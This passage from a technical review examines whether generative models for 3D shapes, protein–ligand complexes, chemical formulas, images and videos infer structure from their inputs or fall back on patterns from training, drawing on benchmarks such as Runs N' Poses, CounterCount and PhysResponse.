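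Kim and Fridovich-Keil tested the idea on small pictures of handwritten digits. They trained a network only on zeros and used it as the prior in simulated CT scans of all ten digits. The scans had 11, 22 or 33 angles with 22 readings each, always fewer readings than the picture's 784 pixels. They reconstructed ten pictures of each digit from ten random sets of angles and measured how much each pixel varied across the ten reconstructions.

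The reconstructions of zeros varied less than those of the other digits, and the difference was largest with 11 angles, where the prior had the most influence. The digits with more variation also had larger errors. For every digit, including the nine it had never seen, the network still improved on a standard reconstruction without a learned prior, so even a mismatched prior was better than none in this test.

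The method needs no examples from the new distribution and no retraining. It can also flag a single image, unlike a classifier that compares two datasets. But the evidence comes from tiny images and one type of network, which was not a diffusion model. The experiment also simulated a new scan for each reconstruction. A hospital would have to divide one scan into parts, leaving fewer measurements for each reconstruction.

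Kim and Fridovich-Keil describe two ways the test could fail. If an ordinary image has more noise than the training data, its reconstructions might vary enough to cause a false alarm. The test would also miss an unfamiliar feature that no measurement registers. For example, if every subset of measurements covered the bar stool's seat but not its backrest, all the reconstructions would give the same value for the backrest, 4.5.

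The test could also fail if the prior were very strong. If the network turned every digit into the same zero regardless of the measurements, the reconstructions would agree perfectly. The method can therefore detect a conflict between the prior and the measurements only if the conflict makes the reconstructions differ from one another.

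## Comparing outputs with training data: 3D shapes, protein complexes and chemical compositions

A researcher who has a generator's training data can compare the generator with a retrieval baseline, a program that finds a training example similar to the new input and returns that example's output. If the baseline scores as well as the generator, the generator's score is not evidence of structural inference, because looking up an answer can achieve the same score.

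This comparison reveals more with some scores than with others. Suppose the customer's three-legged chair has a seat and back that fill 90 small cubes of space, and each leg fills 3. The retrieval baseline returns a training chair that is identical except that it has a fourth leg. A common score for 3D shapes, intersection over union (IoU), divides the volume that two shapes share by the volume that at least one of them fills. The IoU here is 99/102, or about 0.97, so the extra leg lowers the score only about 0.03 below a perfect 1.

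### Recognition and reconstruction of 3D shapes

In *What Do Single-view 3D Reconstruction Networks Learn?*, Tatarchenko, Richter and colleagues (2019) applied this comparison to networks that turn one picture of an object into a 3D model. They distinguished reconstruction, which means working out the shape from cues in the picture such as shading, texture and perspective, from recognition, which means identifying the object and retrieving a suitable shape from a stored collection. A good method probably needs some of both, since one picture doesn't show the whole object.

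They tested three leading networks of the time on ShapeNet, a large collection of computer-made 3D objects in 55 categories, and built two baselines that use only recognition:

- Clustering sorts the training shapes into 500 groups. A classifier picks a group from the picture, and the output is that group's average shape.
- Retrieval trains a network to match pictures with short numerical descriptions of shapes, then returns the training shape with the best match.

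Retrieval had a higher mean and median IoU than all three networks, and gave the best results in 30 of the 55 categories. Clustering beat two of the networks. To calculate how well perfect retrieval would do, the researchers also used the true shape to find the training shape with the highest IoU. This did far better than any real method, which implies that a typical test object had a very similar object in the training set.

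Tatarchenko and colleagues conclude that the networks classify images instead of reconstructing shapes, partly because a statistical test found no significant difference between the networks' and baselines' scores in most categories. But two methods can have the same spread of scores and succeed on different objects. The scores were also low enough that the methods may have been failing in different ways. Half of the retrieved shapes had an IoU below 0.43, and even a shape with an IoU of 0.59 can be obviously different from the correct one. The safer conclusion is that a method could do well on this benchmark without reconstructing shapes.

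The benchmark turned all objects in a category to face the same way. This made recognition easier because a network could output a typical car without working out the camera angle. When the researchers asked for shapes oriented as seen from the camera, retrieval lost much more accuracy than two of the networks did.

For this version they also reported an F-score, which combines the share of the output's surface that lies close to the true surface with the share of the true surface that the output covers. On chairs, the best network scored 0.27, ordinary retrieval 0.20 and perfect retrieval 0.23, so that network was evidently doing more than returning a stored chair. However, a stored shape now had to match the camera angle too, and a network that recognised a type of chair and rotated it correctly could also have outscored retrieval.

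### Predicting shapes from local parts

In *Fostering Generalization in Single-view 3D Reconstruction*, Bechtold, Tatarchenko and colleagues (2021) made the task easier by giving networks the exact distance from the camera to every visible point, so the networks had to predict only the hidden parts. Even so, a standard network trained on single chairs could not reconstruct two chairs side by side.

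They then trained copies of the same network on small square patches of the input, each paired with the matching piece of the 3D shape. To reconstruct an object, the program moves a network across the picture and averages the overlapping pieces. The table gives F-scores, in percent, for networks trained only on chairs and tested on other categories.

| Part of the picture used for each prediction | Full shape | Visible parts | Hidden parts |
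|---|---|---|---|
| Whole picture, 256 pixels wide | 23.3 | 28.6 | 22.7 |
| Patches 64 pixels wide | 42.0 | 67.3 | 27.3 |
| Patches 16 pixels wide | 36.6 | 57.8 | 24.5 |
| Average of five networks, from 16 to 256 pixels | 42.0 | 61.7 | 30.4 |

The whole-picture network did badly even on the visible parts, whose positions were in its input. Bechtold and colleagues attribute this to the network relying on whole shapes from training. All the networks learned from the same chairs, so the training data contained enough information for much better results. A network that predicts small pieces can reuse them in new arrangements, as the video models reused familiar collisions in new scenes. In a test with three training categories, the 64-pixel version reached its full accuracy with 1% of the training objects.

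Accuracy on familiar objects did not reliably predict accuracy on unfamiliar ones. After training on chairs, LDIF, a leading method at the time, scored 59.2 on new chairs but only 14.9 on scenes with two objects. A combination of three patch sizes scored 43.0 on the chairs and 31.2 on the scenes.

Whole-object knowledge still helped with hidden parts. In one example, the whole-picture network correctly added a table leg that the camera couldn't see, and the combined network left it out. The same knowledge can also interfere with visible legs.

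More recent generators learn from much more varied data. SAM 3D, which Meta released in 2025, turns an object in an ordinary photograph into a textured 3D model. Its developers trained it first on synthetic objects and then on real photographs with 3D annotations. In their tests, people preferred its results to those of other recent methods by at least five to one. This is a large improvement for everyday objects, including partly hidden ones, and the weak results from 2019 and 2021 shouldn't be used to judge current systems. But preference tests don't reliably measure how well a model infers structure, because judges could choose a good-looking four-legged chair without noticing that the chair in the photograph has a different number of legs. A stricter test would compare such a generator with retrieval on objects that have no close match in its training data.

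### Accuracy and similarity in protein complexes

Many drugs are small molecules that fit into a pocket on a protein. Co-folding models predict this fit from the protein's amino acid sequence and the molecule's chemical structure. The small molecule's position and shape are called its pose.

Škrinjar and colleagues built a benchmark called Runs N' Poses from 2,600 protein-molecule complexes released after September 2021, the training cutoff of the four models they tested: AlphaFold 3, Chai-1, Protenix and Boltz-1. They counted a prediction as successful if the molecule's atoms were, on average, within 2 ångströms (0.2 nanometres) of their true positions and the distances between molecule and protein were also accurate. All four models succeeded less often on complexes that were less similar to the training data.

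This pattern helps explain the high scores on earlier tests. On PoseBusters, a popular benchmark, 87% of the complexes score above 50 out of 100 for similarity to the training data, so a model's average result there is weak evidence of how well it handles new pockets or new kinds of molecule.

Accuracy could drop because the model relies on training examples or because the unusual cases are harder. Suppose the chair generator draws 90% of ordinary chairs correctly and 40% of unusual ones. If the unusual chairs also have thin legs that are hard to see, a generator that inferred everything from the photograph could get the same scores. The curve alone can't separate these explanations, but comparing the model with a method that doesn't depend on the training set can help.

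Škrinjar and colleagues used Glide, a conventional docking program that fits molecules into proteins using physics-based scoring. They gave it the protein's true shape and the pocket's location, and kept the best of 25 poses. Its success rate was about the same at every level of similarity, so fitting the molecule into the correct pocket was no harder in the unfamiliar cases.

A co-folding model also has to predict the protein's shape, which may be harder for unfamiliar complexes. When Glide was given AlphaFold 3's predicted protein shapes, its success rate also fell at low similarity. Supplying the true location of the pocket only partly helped. The docking test therefore rules out one version of the "harder cases" explanation, but some proteins may still change shape in ways that are hard to predict from a sequence.

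The researchers also built a retrieval baseline. It models the protein on the closest training complex, lays the new molecule over the one in that complex where their structures match, and makes small adjustments so that atoms don't overlap. When the training complex was very similar, the baseline came close to AlphaFold 3 if only the molecule's position counted, but did worse if its distances to the protein also had to be accurate. The baseline had the advantage of using the true answer to choose the closest training complex, so it shows how much a training example could supply but doesn't show how AlphaFold 3 works.

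Other results suggest that the models rely on training examples. Even in fairly unfamiliar cases, with similarity scores between 30 and 40, the protein shared on average more than 60% of its sequence with the closest training example. The models usually found the right pocket but put the molecule in it the wrong way. Boltz-2, which was trained on two more years of data, was not discernibly better than Boltz-1 on cases equally similar to their training data. The new data made more test cases familiar without clearly improving predictions for the rest.

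The models did better on molecules that closely resemble many in the training data, such as variants of amino acids and nucleotides, even in new poses. These molecules accounted for most of the successes at low similarity. Training on a molecule in many pockets may help a model learn how it binds, just as training on a wider range of functions helped small transformers.

All these curves measure how similar the true structure is to the training data, so they don't show how close the wrong predictions are to it. Hasyim points out that the score gives each complex only one value, and instead applies it to the poses a model generates. This is closer to a test for fallback, because it can show whether outputs move toward training poses.

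*Benchmarking Protein–Ligand Cofolding Models*, a study of protein kinases (a large family of enzymes), describes a case in which models predicted a familiar structure instead of the correct one. In a 2025 structure of the kinase LRRK2 with an inhibitor, one amino acid points upward, an orientation absent from earlier entries in the Protein Data Bank, the main public archive of such structures. Boltz-2 and RoseTTAFold3 consistently predicted the usual orientation. AlphaFold 3 predicted the new one in some runs, when the researchers biased its inputs. Predictions with the right overall protein shape placed the inhibitor within 1.3 ångströms of its true position, so a score based on the inhibitor alone would have missed the error.

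### Altered binding sites

Changing the input gives stronger evidence than waiting for an unfamiliar case. In *Investigating whether deep learning models for co-folding learn the physics*, Masters, Mahmoud and Lill (2025) changed proteins so that a molecule should no longer bind in its usual place. Tests with pictures are similar when they alter an image to contradict what a model would normally predict.

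Their main example was the protein CDK2 bound to ATP, the molecule that carries energy in cells. This complex was in the models' training data. The researchers replaced all 11 amino acids that touch ATP, in three different ways. The first version used glycine, the smallest amino acid, which removes most of the contacts. The second used phenylalanine, which is bulky and fills the pocket where ATP binds. The third replaced each amino acid with one of very different size and polarity.

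They then ran physical simulations to estimate how often ATP would stay bound, and compared the results with predictions from AlphaFold 3, RoseTTAFold All-Atom, Chai-1 and Boltz-1.

| Change to the binding site | Simulated probability that ATP is bound | Predicted position of ATP |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.61 | Close to the true pose in all four models |
| All glycine | 0.42 | Same binding mode in all four |
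| All phenylalanine | 0.00 | Entirely inside the old site in two models; the others changed the pose but still favoured the site |
| Dissimilar amino acids | 0.00 | Old site in all four |

The glycine result is weak evidence of fallback. ATP remained bound 42% of the time in the simulations, so leaving it in place was a reasonable prediction. The other two changes are stronger evidence, because ATP was never bound in their simulations and several predictions placed atoms on top of one another, which is wrong wherever the molecule belongs.

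For MEK1, a protein complex outside the training data with a similarity score of 46, three of the four models also kept the molecule near its original pose after every change. The fourth had failed on the unaltered protein.

Masters and colleagues next applied the changes to 285 complexes and ran AlphaFold 3 on each. Before any change, 78% of its more confident predictions had the correct pose. Afterwards, between 42% and 52% still had the original pose, depending on the change. AlphaFold 3 therefore responded to the altered pocket in many cases, but it kept most of the poses it had predicted correctly before.

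The input may be part of the cause. Besides the protein's sequence, most co-folding models use an alignment of related sequences from other organisms, and sometimes the structures of related proteins. Replacing a few amino acids probably doesn't change the results of a search for related proteins. The model then receives an altered sequence together with information that still describes the original family, and it may give more weight to the family information.

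The task format also favours the old pocket, because a co-folding model has to return a pose and has no way to report that the molecule doesn't bind. It could place the molecule elsewhere on the protein, but the old pocket might still be the best guess if binding is assumed, although that doesn't explain the overlapping atoms.

Changes to the molecule gave more mixed results. Masters and colleagues added methyl groups to glucose one at a time, which makes it bulkier and weakens its bonds to the protein. In their simulations, the probability of binding fell from 0.91 to 0.81 after one methyl group and to 0.06 after two. Chai-1 moved the glucose out of the pocket after the first group. The researchers describe this as the expected response, but in their simulations glucose with one methyl group was still likely to bind. AlphaFold 3 and RoseTTAFold All-Atom moved it out gradually as more groups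 were added, and Boltz-1 kept it close to the original site throughout. Most of the models therefore responded to the change in chemistry, but often too little.

Simulations are approximations, so comparisons with measured structures are a useful check. *Towards Accurate Prediction of Mutation-Induced Changes in Protein Structure* (2026) compared predictions with experimental measurements of how single mutations deform proteins. AlphaFold 3 and Boltz-2 had limited accuracy, especially for mutations with the strongest effects.

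### Later models and the developers' response

Of the four models in the Runs N' Poses comparison, only Protenix came with a warning from its developers to expect memorization. Developers of later models have also used the benchmark. Walters, in *We Still Haven’t Found What We’re Looking For*, reviews two newer models, PEARL and an early version of OpenFold3, whose technical reports show that they still have trouble with complexes unlike their training data. *Early-Enrichment Hit Discovery via Reversible-Work c(t) Estimation in Metadynamics (CTMD)* found a similar pattern in a different task, picking out molecules that bind to a protein. Boltz-2 did this better when the molecules resembled ones in a database that supplied much of its training data.

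Isomorphic Labs (2026), the company that developed AlphaFold 3 with Google DeepMind, acknowledged that the model was less accurate on structures unlike its training examples. It also announced a successor, IsoDDE. On the least familiar complexes in Runs N' Poses, with similarity scores of 20 or less, IsoDDE succeeded in 50% of cases and AlphaFold 3 in 23.3%.

If IsoDDE can solve half of these cases, many of the complexes that AlphaFold 3 got wrong were possible to predict. It is less clear why IsoDDE does better, because it is proprietary and Scientific American reports that scientists outside the company can only guess how it works. Better structural inference and broader training data could both raise accuracy on complexes that the benchmark classes as unfamiliar.

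Openly tested models can also do well on new molecules in a familiar protein. *Large-scale prospective evaluation of co-folding across hundreds of Mac1–ligand complexes* compared predictions with 489 measured structures of one enzyme. AlphaFold 3, Chai-1 and Boltz-2 put the centre of the molecule within 2.5 ångströms of its true position in 90% to 92% of cases. A conventional docking program did so in 80%, even though it started from a measured structure of the enzyme. A prediction can have the right centre but the wrong pose, so this test is easier than the one in Runs N' Poses. Still, *Assessing the potential of deep learning for protein–ligand docking* also found that co-folding models generally beat docking methods, despite their difficulty with new binding poses.

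### Chemical compositions and the balance of discovery and hallucination

To propose a new material, a model must produce something its training data doesn't contain. *Tracing the Scientific Discovery Capacity of LLMs to Their Training Data* (Uzunoglu, Revsine and colleagues, 2026) studies how the training set affects a language model's ability to do this. The model receives a list of chemical elements, some desired properties and a description of a crystal's geometry that doesn't identify its atoms. It has to propose the exact formula.

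The researchers fine-tuned two open models, gpt-oss-20b and gemma-3-12b-it, on materials from a November 2024 copy of a public database. They tested the models on formulas that first appeared in the September 2025 copy. A formula that was absent from training counts as a discovery if it is correct and as a hallucination otherwise. This definition of hallucination is broader than usual, because it includes a different material that has all the requested properties.

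They varied the monofact rate, the share of training examples whose combination of elements appears only once:

monofact rate = (number of combinations seen exactly once) / (number of training examples)

The idea comes from a classical method for estimating how much of a distribution a sample has missed. If a furniture shop has sold 100 chairs and 20 of the designs sold only once, the chance that the next sale is a new design is about 20%. A model that matches the training distribution well should therefore produce a new design about 20% of the time.

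Some of these new outputs will be false. Suppose that, given the training data, every plausible new formula has a probability of at least α and at most β of being true. Then, among the plausible formulas that a model generates,

α / (1 − α) ≤ expected discoveries / expected hallucinations ≤ β / (1 − β)

If each formula has an even chance, both limits are 1 and the model should make one hallucination for every discovery. Producing more new outputs would increase the number of both hallucinations and discoveries.

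In the experiments, a higher monofact rate led to more discoveries. With 16 attempts per question, gpt-oss-20b found the recorded formula for 21.3% of the test materials when no combination was unique and for 27.8% when all were. The increase persisted when the researchers held the number of different combinations fixed, so greater variety alone didn't explain it. It disappeared when they repeated the same training data three or five times.

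To measure the shift between the two copies of the database, they compared how often each element occurs. If pᵢ and qᵢ are the shares of element i in two datasets, and mᵢ is the average of the two shares, the Jensen–Shannon divergence is

½ Σ pᵢ log(pᵢ / mᵢ) + ½ Σ qᵢ log(qᵢ / mᵢ)

The divergence is 0 when the shares are identical and grows as they differ more. It was 0.1006 between the training data and the later test materials, and 0.0078, about a thirteenth as large, between the training data and unused materials from the same 2024 copy. If there were only two elements, equally common in training, a divergence of 0.1 (using natural logarithms) would mean a split of about 9 to 1 in the new data, and 0.008 would mean a split of about 5 to 3.

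On the unused 2024 materials, a higher monofact rate made the model propose more formulas outside its training set, and both discoveries and hallucinations increased, as the theory predicts. On the later materials, 98% to 99% of the proposals were already new at every monofact rate, so there was almost no room for an increase. A higher rate instead turned some hallucinations into discoveries. Uzunoglu and colleagues attribute the difference to distribution shift, since their theory applies only to the distribution that produced the training data. The experiment tested only two levels of shift, so it can't show how the balance between discoveries and hallucinations changes as shift grows.

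The model clearly did not copy whole formulas for the later materials, but the task made copying unlikely. The prompt lists the elements, and 72.3% of a sample of 1,000 test materials had a combination of elements that was absent from training, so a copied formula would have contradicted the prompt for those materials. The model could still have fallen back on something more general, such as familiar proportions between elements. Comparing the proportions in its wrong formulas with those in its training data would test this.

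The model did use the evidence. When the researchers removed everything from the prompt except the elements, the share of materials it discovered fell from 27.8% to 13.9%, so half of its success on unfamiliar materials depended on the properties and geometry in the input.

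## Tests of large pretrained models on altered pictures and altered physics

Researchers who altered protein binding sites could check whether a co-folding model moved the molecule. The same idea works for pictures and videos. An experimenter changes one fact about a familiar scene and checks whether the output shows the changed fact or the usual one.

Suppose a vision-language model has to count the legs in a photograph of a three-legged chair. "Three" matches the picture, "four" matches the usual number of legs on a chair, and "two" or "five" suggests a miscount. To tell these errors apart, the experimenter needs to record which wrong answers the model gives as well as how many.

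This test suits large pretrained models because it doesn't require access to their training data. We can be confident without checking the data that most chairs on the internet have four legs. But the test alone can't prove that the frequency of four-legged chairs caused the error, or rule out that the model can't count legs.

### Animals with an extra leg

In *Vision Language Models Are Biased*, Vo, Dang and colleagues (2025) used an image generator to add a leg to pictures of 91 animals, producing 23 three-legged birds and 68 five-legged mammals, and checked the results by hand. They also altered logos, flags and game boards. They tested five leading models from early 2025: Gemini 2.5 Pro, Claude Sonnet 3.7, GPT-4.1, o3 and o4-mini. Every model answered every question correctly on a sample of 66 unaltered pictures.

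The table gives average results on the altered pictures. The last column is the share of answers that gave the usual number divided by the share that were wrong.

| Picture | Change | Accuracy | Share of errors that gave the usual answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Animals | One leg added | 2% | 96% |
| Car and shoe logos | Stripes, circles or other elements changed | 6% | 99% |
| Flags | One star or stripe added or removed | 9% | 98% |
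| Chess and xiangqi (Chinese chess) pieces | One piece removed or replaced | 26% | 92% |
| Game boards | One row or column added or removed | 2% | 96% |
| Invented grids | One cell breaks the pattern | 22% | 56% |

A seventh task used optical illusions, such as two equal circles that look unequal because of their surroundings. In the altered versions, the circles really were unequal. Average accuracy was 78% on the originals and 24% on the altered versions, well below the 50% expected from guessing.

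The researchers invented the grids, so no model could have learned their contents in training. The "usual" answer for the odd cell was the one that fitted the cells around it, and more than half the models' errors gave this answer. The models therefore favour patterns within a picture as well as facts they remember.

The animal pictures were clear. In a test with 78 people, those who saw each altered picture for two seconds counted the legs correctly 94% of the time, and even those who saw it for a fifth of a second were right half the time. Newer models improved unevenly. GPT-5, which OpenAI released in August 2025, scored 85% on the chess pieces but only 5% on the animals.

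### Whether the models can see and count the legs

Vo and colleagues tested whether the image encoder's output in LLaVA-OneVision, a small open model, contained information about the extra leg. A linear probe fitted to that output could tell four-legged from five-legged mammals 95% of the time, yet the complete model answered "four" for 99% of the five-legged ones. The researchers conclude that the language part of the model overrides the visual evidence.

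Two details weaken this conclusion. The five-legged pictures had gone through an extra round of editing, so the probe may have detected traces of the editing instead of the leg. The model also did badly when it had no usual answer to fall back on. It could tell four plain rectangles from five only 66% of the time, although a probe on its last layer made no errors, so it often failed to use information it had.

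Models responded differently to prompting. GPT-4.1's accuracy on the animals was 10% with no help and 24% when the prompt included two labelled examples, one of an ordinary animal and one of an altered one. Adding a hint that the animal in question had an unusual number of legs raised accuracy to 61%. Like the gains from examples that Wang and colleagues found, this suggests that GPT-4.1 could count the legs but usually didn't.

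The same help affected o4-mini differently. Its share of usual answers fell from 97% to 13%, but its accuracy rose only to 8%. Nearly 80% of its answers were now wrong in some other way, so reliance on the usual number was not its only problem.

Pointing to the legs before answering worked much better. With this method, Molmo-72B, an open model whose training included pointing at objects in pictures, answered correctly for 90% of the animals. Locating each leg is a form of structural inference, since it works as well for five legs as for four.

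### Separating recall from poor counting

Poor counting is a serious rival explanation to reliance on training data. The Decoder's *Even the best AI models fail at visual tasks toddlers handle easily* reports a test in which the best model counted 3D blocks correctly only 20.5% of the time. The models tested included GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3 Pro, both from late 2025.

*CounterCount* (Alzahrani, Bin Hemid and colleagues, 2026) reduced this problem by using mostly small numbers. It has 554 pairs of pictures, such as a cat with one tail and the same cat with three. Sixteen models, including GPT-5.6 Luna and Claude Sonnet 5, answered four-option questions about the pictures. They averaged 91.6% on the ordinary pictures and 49.5% on the altered ones, while people scored 98.9% and 97.5%.

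When the models answered wrongly about altered pictures, they gave the usual number 77% of the time. Choosing at random among the three wrong options would have produced it only about a third of the time. When the models answered without options, about 74% of their wrong answers were the usual number.

According to The Decoder, researchers put 200 questions about images to models such as GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3 Pro without supplying the images, and all the models described visual details in more than 60% of cases. This shows how readily models answer without visual evidence, but it isn't fallback, because no input contradicted the answers.

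The size and direction of the change give better evidence. Accuracy on altered pictures fell from 69% when the correct number was two to 20% when it was seven or more, so difficulty with counting still played a part. But accuracy was also low when the correct number was zero or one, which should be easiest to count. The researchers had removed something from most of those pictures. The models gave the usual number about 65% of the time after a removal, compared with 22% to 36% after an addition.

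Alzahrani and colleagues then tried to make the models rely less on the usual number.

| Method | Models tested | Gain in accuracy on altered pictures |
|---|---|---|
| Blur everything except the parts to be counted | 16 | 4.3 points |
| Warn that some pictures are altered | 16 | 4.3 points |
| Let the model reason before answering | 4 | 3.8 points |
| Increase the model's attention to the parts to be counted | 14 | 3.3 points |

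Each method also reduced the share of usual answers, as expected if the models are recalling those answers. But the gains are small next to the 48-point gap between models and people on altered pictures. The attention result is an upper limit, because the researchers chose the best of 12 settings for each model. Replacing "parrot" with "animal" in the question changed almost nothing, so recognising the parrot in the picture is probably enough to trigger the usual answer.

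The newest models did not do best on altered pictures. Claude Sonnet 5 had the highest score on ordinary pictures, 96.9%, but scored only 47.5% on altered ones, while the open model Gemma-4-31B scored 64.6%. The main results come from models with reasoning switched off, so they may understate what current systems can do with it on. The four models tested with reasoning on were all open.

### Videos with requested physics

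Researchers can test video generators in a similar way by changing the physics of a scene. Early tests did not isolate one change at a time. *Do generative video models understand physical principles?* (Motamed, Culp and colleagues, January 2025) introduced Physics-IQ, a set of 396 real videos of 66 events, such as a row of dominoes falling with a rubber duck in the way. Each generator received the opening of a video and had to continue it for five seconds. A program compared where, when and how much things moved with the real video, on a scale where two recordings of the same event score 100%. The generators included Sora and Runway Gen 3, and the best one scored 29.5%.

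That score is now mainly of historical interest. It also doesn't show the direction of the errors, since a generator that let the dominoes fall past the duck and one that blurred the scene could both score badly. Kang, Yue and colleagues could measure the direction because they trained their video models from scratch. But with pretrained generators, researchers have to vary the physics and measure how the output changes.

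*PhysWeep* (Khanbayov and Kurban, September 2026) tests whether video generators follow requested values for gravity, friction, bounciness, spring stiffness, and the frequency and damping of a pendulum. It gave three older open generators a first frame and a text description of the physics. A program then tracked the object in the generated video and calculated which value best explained its motion. The slope of the calculated values against the requested ones is 1 if the generator follows the request exactly and 0 if the request has no effect. The method gave a slope of 1.0001 on videos from a simulator.

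When the requested gravity for a falling object ranged from 5 to 15 metres per second squared, the slopes were −0.015 for LTX-Video, 0.070 for CogVideoX and −0.025 for DynamiCrafter. LTX-Video mostly left the object near its starting position. CogVideoX often produced a smooth fall, but its speed depended on the seed, a number that determines the random starting noise. The apparent gravity was about 11.4 with one seed and about 7.1 with another, regardless of the gravity requested.

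Khanbayov and Kurban reject two explanations for this: reversion to one default value, such as Earth's gravity, and imitation of the nearest familiar value. Under either one, the same request would produce the same gravity with every seed. But a generator could also fall back on its training prior by ignoring the request and drawing a random sample from everything it had learned, and then gravity would vary with the seed. The bouncing-ball results are harder to explain this way. CogVideoX and DynamiCrafter often produced almost perfect bounces whatever the request, although real balls lose energy each time they bounce.

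The evidence is limited because ten of the eighteen combinations of generator and quantity produced no usable motion. The seed clearly determined the result in five of the eight combinations with enough data to check. The scenes were also simple drawings, unlike most of the videos such generators learn from.

*PhysResponse* (Li, Zhang and colleagues, November 2026) tested ten generators, including several newer ones, on 100 scenes in which household objects slide, fall and collide. The prompts specified physical values such as gravity, friction and starting speed. To measure the physics of a generated video, the researchers replayed the scene in a simulator with different values and found the values that best matched the motion. On physically correct videos, this method had errors of 1% to 4%. The lowest error by any generator was 74% for gravity, 69% for friction and 54% for speed.

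The researchers also checked whether requests for stronger gravity led to stronger apparent gravity within the same scene. The rank correlation, which is 1 if the two always rise together, was between −0.13 and 0.16 for the generators and 0.77 for correct videos. In one example, the prompt specified the Moon's gravity, 1.62 metres per second squared, and MiniMax-H3 generated motion that matched a gravity of 11.8.

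A second test used 51 pairs of scenes in which a small change reverses the outcome. For example, a fast book tips a can onto a shelf, but a slow book leaves it on the table. A generator that ignores the speed can get at most one of the two outcomes right. The results table gives the share of pairs with both outcomes correct, counting only pairs in which the outcome was clear enough to judge.

| Generator | Movement (1 = correct distance) | Both correct, standard prompts | Both correct, detailed prompts |
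|---|---|---|---|
| Wan2.2-I2V-A14B | 0.63 | 31% | 42% |
| MiniMax-H3 | 0.80 | 23% | 19% |
| Cosmos3-Nano | 0.66 | 12% | 15% |
| HunyuanVideo-1.5 | 0.10 | 14% | 13% |
| PhysRVG | 0.01 | 0% | 0% |

Wan followed the change most often, but some of the prompts described the outcome as well as the physics. When the prompts left out the outcome, no generator got more than 12% of the pairs right, so some of the successes probably came from following the text. In 929 of 2,385 comparisons, the generated video had the correct outcome despite a large error in gravity.

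These results are strong evidence that the generators don't follow requested physics, but weaker evidence that they fall back on usual physics. PhysRVG's objects hardly moved, unlike objects in most videos of collisions. Errors that clustered around familiar values would be clearer evidence of fallback, but Li and colleagues don't report such a pattern.

### A law without a starting state

A generator might fail these tests because it hasn't learned the law of motion. It might also have learned the law but interpret the request incorrectly, infer the wrong starting state, or depart from the correct motion partway through. *Physical Laws without Physics Loss?*, the forced-response study from November 2026, aimed to separate such causes. In it, Li and colleagues (a different team) fine-tuned six pretrained generators on simulated videos of a lamp swinging from a shaking ceiling.

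Hunyuan, one of the six generators, could continue a wide swing after two seconds of true motion but could not start one from a single frame. Wide swings take longer than narrow ones, and Hunyuan could have copied this timing from the two seconds it was given. To test for copying, the researchers replaced those two seconds with artificial swings that took the same time at any width. Copying would have removed the extra time for wide swings, but it shrank only slightly for the five generators that had reproduced it.

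A single frame shows a position but no velocity, which probably explains why Hunyuan's lamp never started to fall. Errors in the state also built up during longer videos. The generators produced twelve seconds of video in two-second pieces, each continuing from the end of the last. Supplying true frames at these joins instead of generated ones reduced the horizontal error by 61% to 76%.

The study also found that a generator's output could depend more on the picture than on a number it was given. The generators received the pendulum's length as a number, but the image also showed it. When the researchers changed only the number, which should have changed the timing by 17%, Wan's timing barely changed. The number and the picture had always agreed in training, so training did little to make the generators rely on the number. If other generators also rely mainly on the picture, requesting the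 Moon's gravity might have little effect even in a generator that simulates falling well. This could explain part of the *PhysResponse* results. It is less convincing for *PhysWeep*, where DynamiCrafter still ignored the requested gravity when two frames showed how far the object should fall.

The lamp results include evidence both for and against fallback. With pendulums shorter or longer than any in the fine-tuning videos, the timing of the swings in Wan's videos implied a length within about 6% of the true one, while the nearest training length was at least 14% away, so Wan was not imitating the nearest training case. But every fine-tuning video had the ceiling support at the centre, and when the researchers moved it 750 millimetres away, four of the six generators shifted it back toward the centre by 75 to 288 millimetres. This meets the main criteria for fallback, since the input showed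 the new position and the error was in the direction of the training data.

Before fine-tuning, none of the generators produced a normal swing in 60 test cases, and the study doesn't show that they knew the law at that point. Two models trained from scratch on the same lamp videos also learned that wide swings take longer, so the videos alone could teach this. But neither model kept the lamp's shape when given a single starting frame with the lamp at 45° or 60°. Pretraining seems to have helped more with unfamiliar positions than with the law.

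Some failures remained even when the model had the correct state. Wan learned to simulate a block that rocks and hits the floor, but the block lost less than a third of the speed it should have lost at each impact. With true frames supplied at the joins, the loss was still below half the correct amount. A wrong video is therefore weak evidence that a model lacks a physical law, but the evidence can be stronger if the video is still wrong when the model is given the correct state.

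### New mathematical proofs

These failures don't show that pretrained models can only repeat their training data. By late 2026, language models had proved mathematical conjectures that had been open for decades. In *Working with academic communities to build scientific understanding* (October 2026), OpenAI published its models' proof of the local smoothing conjecture, a 1991 problem about how sharply waves can focus. Mathematicians had previously proved only special cases, such as waves in two dimensions, so the models could not have retrieved the full proof from their training data.

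A new proof can still consist of familiar kinds of steps, like the long programs that a small transformer executed correctly because its training had covered each operation. Counting a dog's legs also takes only familiar steps, so the difference in performance may come partly from how the question is posed. The conditions of a mathematical problem are written out, but a model shown a picture of a five-legged dog gets no warning that the usual answer is wrong. The hint that raised GPT-4.1's accuracy from 24% to 61% gave such a warning, although the more general warning in *CounterCount* helped much less.

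## How far fine-tuning on new examples restores performance

Vafa and colleagues fine-tuned their orbit transformer to find out what it had already learned. Fine-tuning is also the obvious way to repair a model that fails on unfamiliar inputs, by training it further on examples of them. The measure of a repair is how much of the lost performance it restores and how many examples that takes.

Suppose the furniture company starts selling bar stools, and its model has to learn their average seat height. On the scale used before, ordinary chairs average 0 and the stools average m. Before it sees any stools, the model expects an average near 0, and its uncertainty about that average has variance t². The stools themselves vary around m with variance 1. After n stools, Bayes' rule gives

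estimate = (average of the n stools) × nt² / (1 + nt²)

The average of the n stools is m in expectation, so the expected remaining error is

m / (1 + nt²)

With t² = 0.25, the error shrinks as follows.

| Stools seen | Recovery | Remaining error, m = 1 | Remaining error, m = 5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0% | 1 | 5 |
| 4 | 50% | 0.5 | 2.5 |
| 12 | 75% | 0.25 | 1.25 |
| 36 | 90% | 0.1 | 0.5 |

Reaching an error of 0.5 takes 4 stools when m = 1 and 36 when m = 5. But recovery after any given number of stools is the same in both cases, because m cancels out. A study could therefore report 90% recovery for both a mild shift and a severe one, even though the severe one left five times as much error.

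A model that gives less weight to the old average adapts faster. With t² = 1, it needs only 9 stools instead of 36 to adapt to the larger shift. But chance variation also affects its estimates more. If t² were enormous, its estimate after one stool would be the height of that stool, which typically differs from the true average by about one standard deviation.

### What neural networks add

This model learns only one number, whereas a neural network learns millions. A network trained on five photographs of stools can reduce its training loss by reproducing those photographs, including details such as a scratched leg or the wallpaper in the background. Because of this overfitting, longer training on a small set can make new outputs worse.

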